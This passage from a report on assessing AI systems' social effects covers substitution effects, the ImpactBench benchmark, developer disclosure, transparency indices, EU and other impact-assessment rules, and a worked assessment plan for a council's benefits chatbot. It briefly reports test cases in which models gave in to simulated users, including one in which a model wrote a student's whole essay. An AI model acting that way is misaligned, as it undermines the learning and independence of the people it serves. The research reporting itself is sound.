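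If ChatGPT were withdrawn, some users would stop using AI altogether. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Fourteen (about 20%) said they would switch to a competitor, and 10 (14.5%) said they would stop using AI tools. If all users split the same way as those 24 when ChatGPT was withdrawn, about four in ten would give up AI. The sample is tiny, and the real share is likely to be lower because people who would leave over a price rise are probably less attached to AI than those who would stay.

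Switching also takes money and effort. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at an average of $1.86 per million, although open models reached about 90% of their performance for $0.23. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which cites these figures, concludes that customers pay extra for reliability and to avoid the cost of moving. It adds that a large enough saving can still persuade them to switch, and gives the example of the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek. A model's marginal effect is therefore likely to be larger in the first weeks after its withdrawal than a year later.

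The marginal effect can have the opposite sign to the joint effect. Even if teenagers would be better off with no chatbots at all, withdrawing one that handles distressed teenagers well does harm if its users move to one that handles them badly.

### Dividing up a joint effect

One response is to assess the whole sector. A sector-wide figure is enough for a government that wants to pay for training, but a developer can't use it to decide what to change, and neither can a buyer use it to choose between products.

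Another method is to give each model a share of the total. If the three vendors have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market, their models could be assigned six, three and one of the ten posts. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, instead averages what each model contributes when the models are added one at a time in every possible order. Whichever model comes first removes all ten posts, and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each is assigned about 3.3 posts, whatever its market share.

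The result also depends on who is included in the Shapley calculation. The posts disappear only if the retailer decides to hire fewer people and at least one model is available. If the retailer is included, it is assigned 7.5 of the ten lost posts and each model about 0.8. The total of ten was measured, but no further measurement can show which way of dividing it is correct. Shares could still be useful for something like a levy, as long as everyone understands that the rule for setting them is a political choice.

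The remaining response is to assess only what a developer controls, as in the argument that assessors should concentrate on what a new version could fix. This avoids the substitution problem, because an evaluator can give several models the same task and compare them. But all three vendors could pass such an assessment and the ten posts could still disappear. Separate assessments are therefore most useful where models differ, and a sector-wide study is most useful where they would all have much the same effect.

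### Does a model's behaviour predict its effects on people?

Models differ considerably in how they treat users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, published in October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared ten models on 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Some metrics measure helpful behaviour, such as inviting users to weigh up a decision for themselves, while others measure whether a model avoids harmful behaviour, such as claiming to understand users better than their families do.

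All the conversations were between AI models. For each metric, one model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model played the user for up to six turns and tried to make the model under test fail, and a third judged the result. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student short of time asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline, and the model ended up writing the whole essay.

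Scores for avoiding harm ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so the choice of model affects how users are treated under pressure. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so the scores don't measure how often models behave badly in ordinary use. The scores also apply to models reached through a programming interface, and a finished product may have extra safeguards. The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. However, experts judged the sample conversations to be a proper test of a metric in only 20 of 33 assessments.

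Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that they measured behaviour and not its consequences, so a model's passing a test of supporting independence does not show that it makes anyone more independent.

The limited evidence suggests that a model's behaviour predicts some social effects but not others. In the previous section's four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, warmth increased some people's attachment but had no measurable effect on their emotional health. Researchers could test ImpactBench's learning metrics in the same way, by creating two versions of one model, one that passes the metrics and one that fails them. They could then give each version to randomly chosen classes and compare the students' marks in exams taken without AI. Comparing two commercial models would be less informative, because they differ in many other ways.

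### Describing the context before choosing a test

Even a good measurement can mislead if the assessor misunderstands how people use the system. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn that people may credit or blame a model for results that come from workloads, incentives or the way staff use it. They propose that an organisation describe the context before choosing tests. It would ask managers, users and affected people what matters to them, turn vague worries into things it can observe, and write down how the system might lead to each result (a *linking mechanism*, in their terms).

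One example is a publicly owned railway that wants AI to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about the candidates. One way the ranking could affect hiring is that recruiters short of time may accept the top-ranked applicants without looking further. A test of the ranking software alone can't detect this. The railway would need to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself. If recruiters overruled 20% of rankings in a quiet month and 5% in a busy one, with the same software, workload would be a more likely cause of the difference than the model.

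The proposal is untested, since the railway is hypothetical. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills to do this work and that their internal records are often incomplete or out of date. Describing the context also doesn't show what would have happened without the system, but it can help an organisation decide which records to start keeping while a comparison is still possible. If the retailer had written down that an assistant might take the simple calls trainees learn from, it could have recorded planned vacancies and trainees' calls for a year before buying one. It could also have introduced the assistant in some call centres later than in others.

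## Who assesses these effects, and how an assessment can cover them

The retailer can count its own trainees, but only its vendor can find out how much electricity the assistant uses and what the people who rate its answers earn. Reuel and colleagues measured how much of this information developers publish and how much outside researchers add. Between July and October 2025, they gathered 186 first-party reports released with new models, such as technical papers, press releases and model cards (short documents that describe a model). They also gathered 248 later sources, of which third parties wrote 211 and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside competitors' models.

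The team scored the sources on the seven base-system categories that Solaiman and colleagues proposed, from bias to data work. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: nothing about the category
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the model may show bias
- 2: a concrete result, with little about how the developer got it
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context

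Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the sampling. A release report describes a whole model and gets a zero for every category it omits, whereas the team found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of a particular category, so nearly all had something to score. The 0.77 is also uncertain, because the paper gives the same figure for universities alone and lower figures for industry (0.56), non-profits (0.56) and governments (0.36). Its quarterly averages work out at 0.56 for the 186 release reports, so 0.77 may include developers' later publications. On either figure, the average release report scored below the level of a vague mention per category.

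Data work received the least coverage. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned it, and third parties added almost nothing. Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't see a contractor's payroll records.

Environmental reporting has declined. Yearly averages calculated from the paper's quarterly figures fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023, rose slightly in 2024, and fell to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The mix of developers changed over this period, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same company. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. But bias scores across all developers rose again in the last quarter of the study.

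### Why developers leave things out

In September 2025 the team interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required, and that their company plays down bias because of the political climate. Another said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

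Toxic and offensive output got more attention than other categories, partly because it is easier to define and partly because companies already treat it as a risk to their reputation. For the other categories, interviewees complained of too few staff and a lack of meaningful tests. Some information is hard to get even inside a company. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal a data centre's postcode, which a developer needs to work out its emissions.

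These reasons need different remedies. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard templates, shared tools for measuring energy use, and legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith. Templates and tools would help developers who don't know how to measure something. They wouldn't help much with electricity use, which several developers reported in detail in 2022, so developers who don't report it are more likely to lack a reason to do so than a way to measure it. A legal duty to report electricity use, or customers who demand the figures, would do more.

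The study scored disclosure rather than quality, so a developer could get a 3 for a badly designed test or for a careful account of very high emissions. It left out the five societal categories because they depend on how people use a model, so it does not show whether anyone assesses effects on jobs, inequality or trust. Few interviewees came from outside Europe and North America. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, though they applied the same procedure to everything in it.

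### Three other counts

Developers had few tests to run in 2023. Most of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues had found by that October tested only the model. Of all the evaluations they found, three-quarters examined only text, four covered audio and none covered video. Researchers have since built much larger collections, such as ImpactBench, which has 809 metrics, but these measure models' behaviour, not their effects on society.

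*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had rewritten many of the questions and added companies, so the fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, but some of it is real. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

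The index covers energy, carbon and water, and the pay, location and legal protection of data workers. Its three environmental questions concern the final training run, which accounted for under 4% of the computing for the speech model Moshi. A company could therefore get full marks on them while leaving out most of its footprint, although a separate question covers how much computing went into experiments. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. That fits what the interviewees said about sales, because business customers, unlike people using a free chatbot, can ask for documents before they sign a contract.

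*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider group of developers, including individuals who post models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of about 461,000 model cards, 64,000 had a section on risks, but nearly 53,000 of those contained only the site's blank template. The team used GPT-4o to extract the risks from the rest, and compared them with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository of risks listed by researchers and with 869 incidents from a public database. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up less than 2% of the risks developers mentioned, 18% of those in the repository and 4% of the incidents.

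Incident databases miss slow harms, so the 4% doesn't show that researchers worry too much. Both groups, however, gave malicious uses such as fraud a smaller share of their lists than these uses had among the incidents. Malicious uses accounted for 22% of incidents, but 17% of researchers' risks and only 4% of developers'. An assessor who relied on either group's list alone would start with a distorted view of the risks.

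### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act is the most important new legal duty. The European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they have to describe:

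- the process in which they will use it, and how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if a risk materialises, including how they will handle complaints

They then send the results to the authority that supervises the market and update the assessment when something changes. In similar cases they can rely on an earlier assessment. An accompanying recital suggests involving representatives of affected groups "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the organisation.

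Legislators have postponed this duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start of the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of their existing data protection assessments. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire that organisations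 will fill in.

Article 27 would not apply to the retailer, because it is a private shop with a customer-service tool. The article also exempts AI that helps to run critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. Other parts of the Act do touch on infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models have to document their models' energy consumption for regulators, but not for the public. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers the most capable models.

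Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Officials answer a questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions about people, and their answers place the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and at the top two a person has to make the final decision. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for judging risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users study the context, consult affected people, rate the risks and plan how to reduce them. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives any organisation voluntary guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and societies.

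| | Who uses it | Effects on people | Jobs, power and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services | Risks to the rights of the groups they identify | Only where someone's rights are at risk |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | Rights, health and economic interests | A decision's effect on an ecosystem, but not the computers' own electricity use |
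| HUDERIA | Volunteers, mainly in government | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Only through their effect on those |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Individuals, groups and societies | Room for all three, at the organisation's discretion |

The two instruments with legal force are therefore narrower than the voluntary standard. A public body could comply fully with either one without assessing the effects on its trainees.

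There is little evidence that such assessments change decisions. The EU duty can't provide any yet, because nobody has had to comply with it. The first assessments may also be weak, because many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025). Canada's design is more promising because the score triggers requirements, but that also gives a department a reason to choose answers that keep the score low. A completed questionnaire also doesn't show what the department would have done without it. The audit of face-analysis systems is still better evidence than anything these four instruments have produced, because the audited companies later had less biased products than similar unaudited ones.

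### A procedure for a council's assistant

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) covers planning, scoping, risk analysis and the participation of affected people. The procedure here uses similar steps but extends them to jobs, prices and power, and links each measurement to a decision.

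Suppose a city council is considering an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit in English and Bengali. It expects 200,000 questions a year, a tenth of them in Bengali. The phone team that now answers these questions hires eight trainees a year, many of whom go on to become benefits officers. The council has to decide by 1 March whether to sign a two-year contract, and would launch the assistant on 1 September.

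**Setting the boundary.** The assessment should start with the decision it will inform, which here is whether to sign. The council includes the model, the web page, the phone team and the people the vendor pays to rate answers. It leaves the regional grid to the energy regulator and records this so nobody assumes the council has checked it. It also records that the assistant will explain the rules but not decide who is entitled to benefits. In the EU, letting the assistant decide would probably make the system high-risk and trigger Article 27.

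**The council should name the affected groups** and talk to them before it chooses what to measure. Residents who ask questions in either language are the obvious group, but the system also affects people without internet access, the phone team, future trainees, the vendor's raters and the data centre's neighbours. Bengali-speaking residents might explain that many of them speak Sylheti, a related language, and type it in Latin letters. A test in standard written Bengali would then miss the questions they are most likely to ask.

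An assessment can cover each category by giving it an indicator, an owner, a date and a threshold. The owner is the person or organisation that has to produce the figure. The thresholds in the table are invented, and another council might reasonably choose different ones.

| Category | Indicator | Owner | Date | Threshold and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of 1,000 questions per language that the assistant gets wrong | Benefits manager | February; every model update | Over 4%: no service in that language |
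| Performance gap | Difference between the two error rates | Benefits manager | February; every model update | Over 2 points: no launch in either language without longer Bengali phone hours |
| Privacy | Personal details that testers extract in 500 attempts | Security officer | February; every model update | One confirmed leak: no launch |
| Overreliance | Share of 200 volunteers who accept a planted wrong answer | Local university | July | Over a third: every answer links to the rule and offers a call |
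| Cost by language | Tokens per Bengali answer divided by tokens per English answer | Purchasing officer | February; every bill | Over 1.3: vendor charges per answer, or no contract |
| Energy and water | Amount per answer, and the data centre's location | Vendor | February; yearly | No figures: no contract |
| Data work | Raters' hourly pay, counting unpaid waiting time | Vendor, with an outside auditor | February; yearly | Below a local living wage: vendor raises pay or loses the contract |
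| Take-up | Share of entitled households that receive benefit, by language | Council statistician | February; every six months | Falls 3 points more in districts with the assistant: phone service returns |
| Trainee posts | Trainees hired in the past year | Head of personnel, with the union | February; every September | Fewer than six: no more calls move to the assistant until there is another training route |

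The number of questions in a test limits which thresholds make sense. If the assistant gets about 3% of questions wrong in both languages, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.5 points with 1,000 questions per language. With 400 questions per language, it could easily produce a gap of 2.4 points, so a 2-point threshold would often raise a false alarm.

Setting thresholds also means the council settles trade-offs early. Suppose the February test finds that 2% of English answers and 5% of Bengali answers are wrong. Under the first row, the Bengali version doesn't launch. That protects Bengali speakers from bad advice, but English speakers would get answers at midnight while Bengali speakers still waited for the phone line to open. The second row therefore allows the English launch only if Bengali phone hours are extended. Without that row, officials would have to settle this trade-off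 in August, after announcing a launch date.

The energy row needs much less work than the others. At Bahi's estimate of 0.34 watt-hours for a short answer, 200,000 answers a year would use 68 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American household uses in two and a half days, so a detailed study of the council's own load would waste money. The council asks vendors for the figures because regulators and researchers need them and a paying customer can insist. If every vendor refused, the council would have to give up either the rule or the assistant, so it would do better to demand the figures jointly with other councils.

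**Monitoring after release.** The council first launches the assistant in half its districts so that it can compare take-up with the other half. Suppose the vendor fixes the Bengali version, but a year later take-up among Bengali-speaking households has dropped from 71% to 66% in districts with the assistant and from 71% to 70% elsewhere. The extra fall of 4 points crosses the threshold, so the phone service returns. The cause could still be something else, such as a badly run office, so the statistician should call some of the households that stopped claiming before anyone blames the model.

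Suppose also that the council hired only five trainees that year. The head of personnel blames budget cuts, and the union blames the assistant. The council can act before settling this, because it will run short of benefits officers in either case and needs another way to train them. Thresholds are most useful when the response makes sense whatever the cause, since causes are often the hardest thing to establish.

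Councillors may have good reasons to overrule a threshold, but they should have to do so by a recorded vote and publish the reason. Otherwise, the table could become the kind of formality that critics of impact assessment describe. Another council that buys the same assistant could reuse the accuracy and privacy results if its housing benefit rules are the same, but it would need its own figures for trainees and take-up. If the vendor replaces the model in the second year, the council must repeat the February tests, but the counts of trainees and claimants can continue without a break because they describe the service rather than the model.
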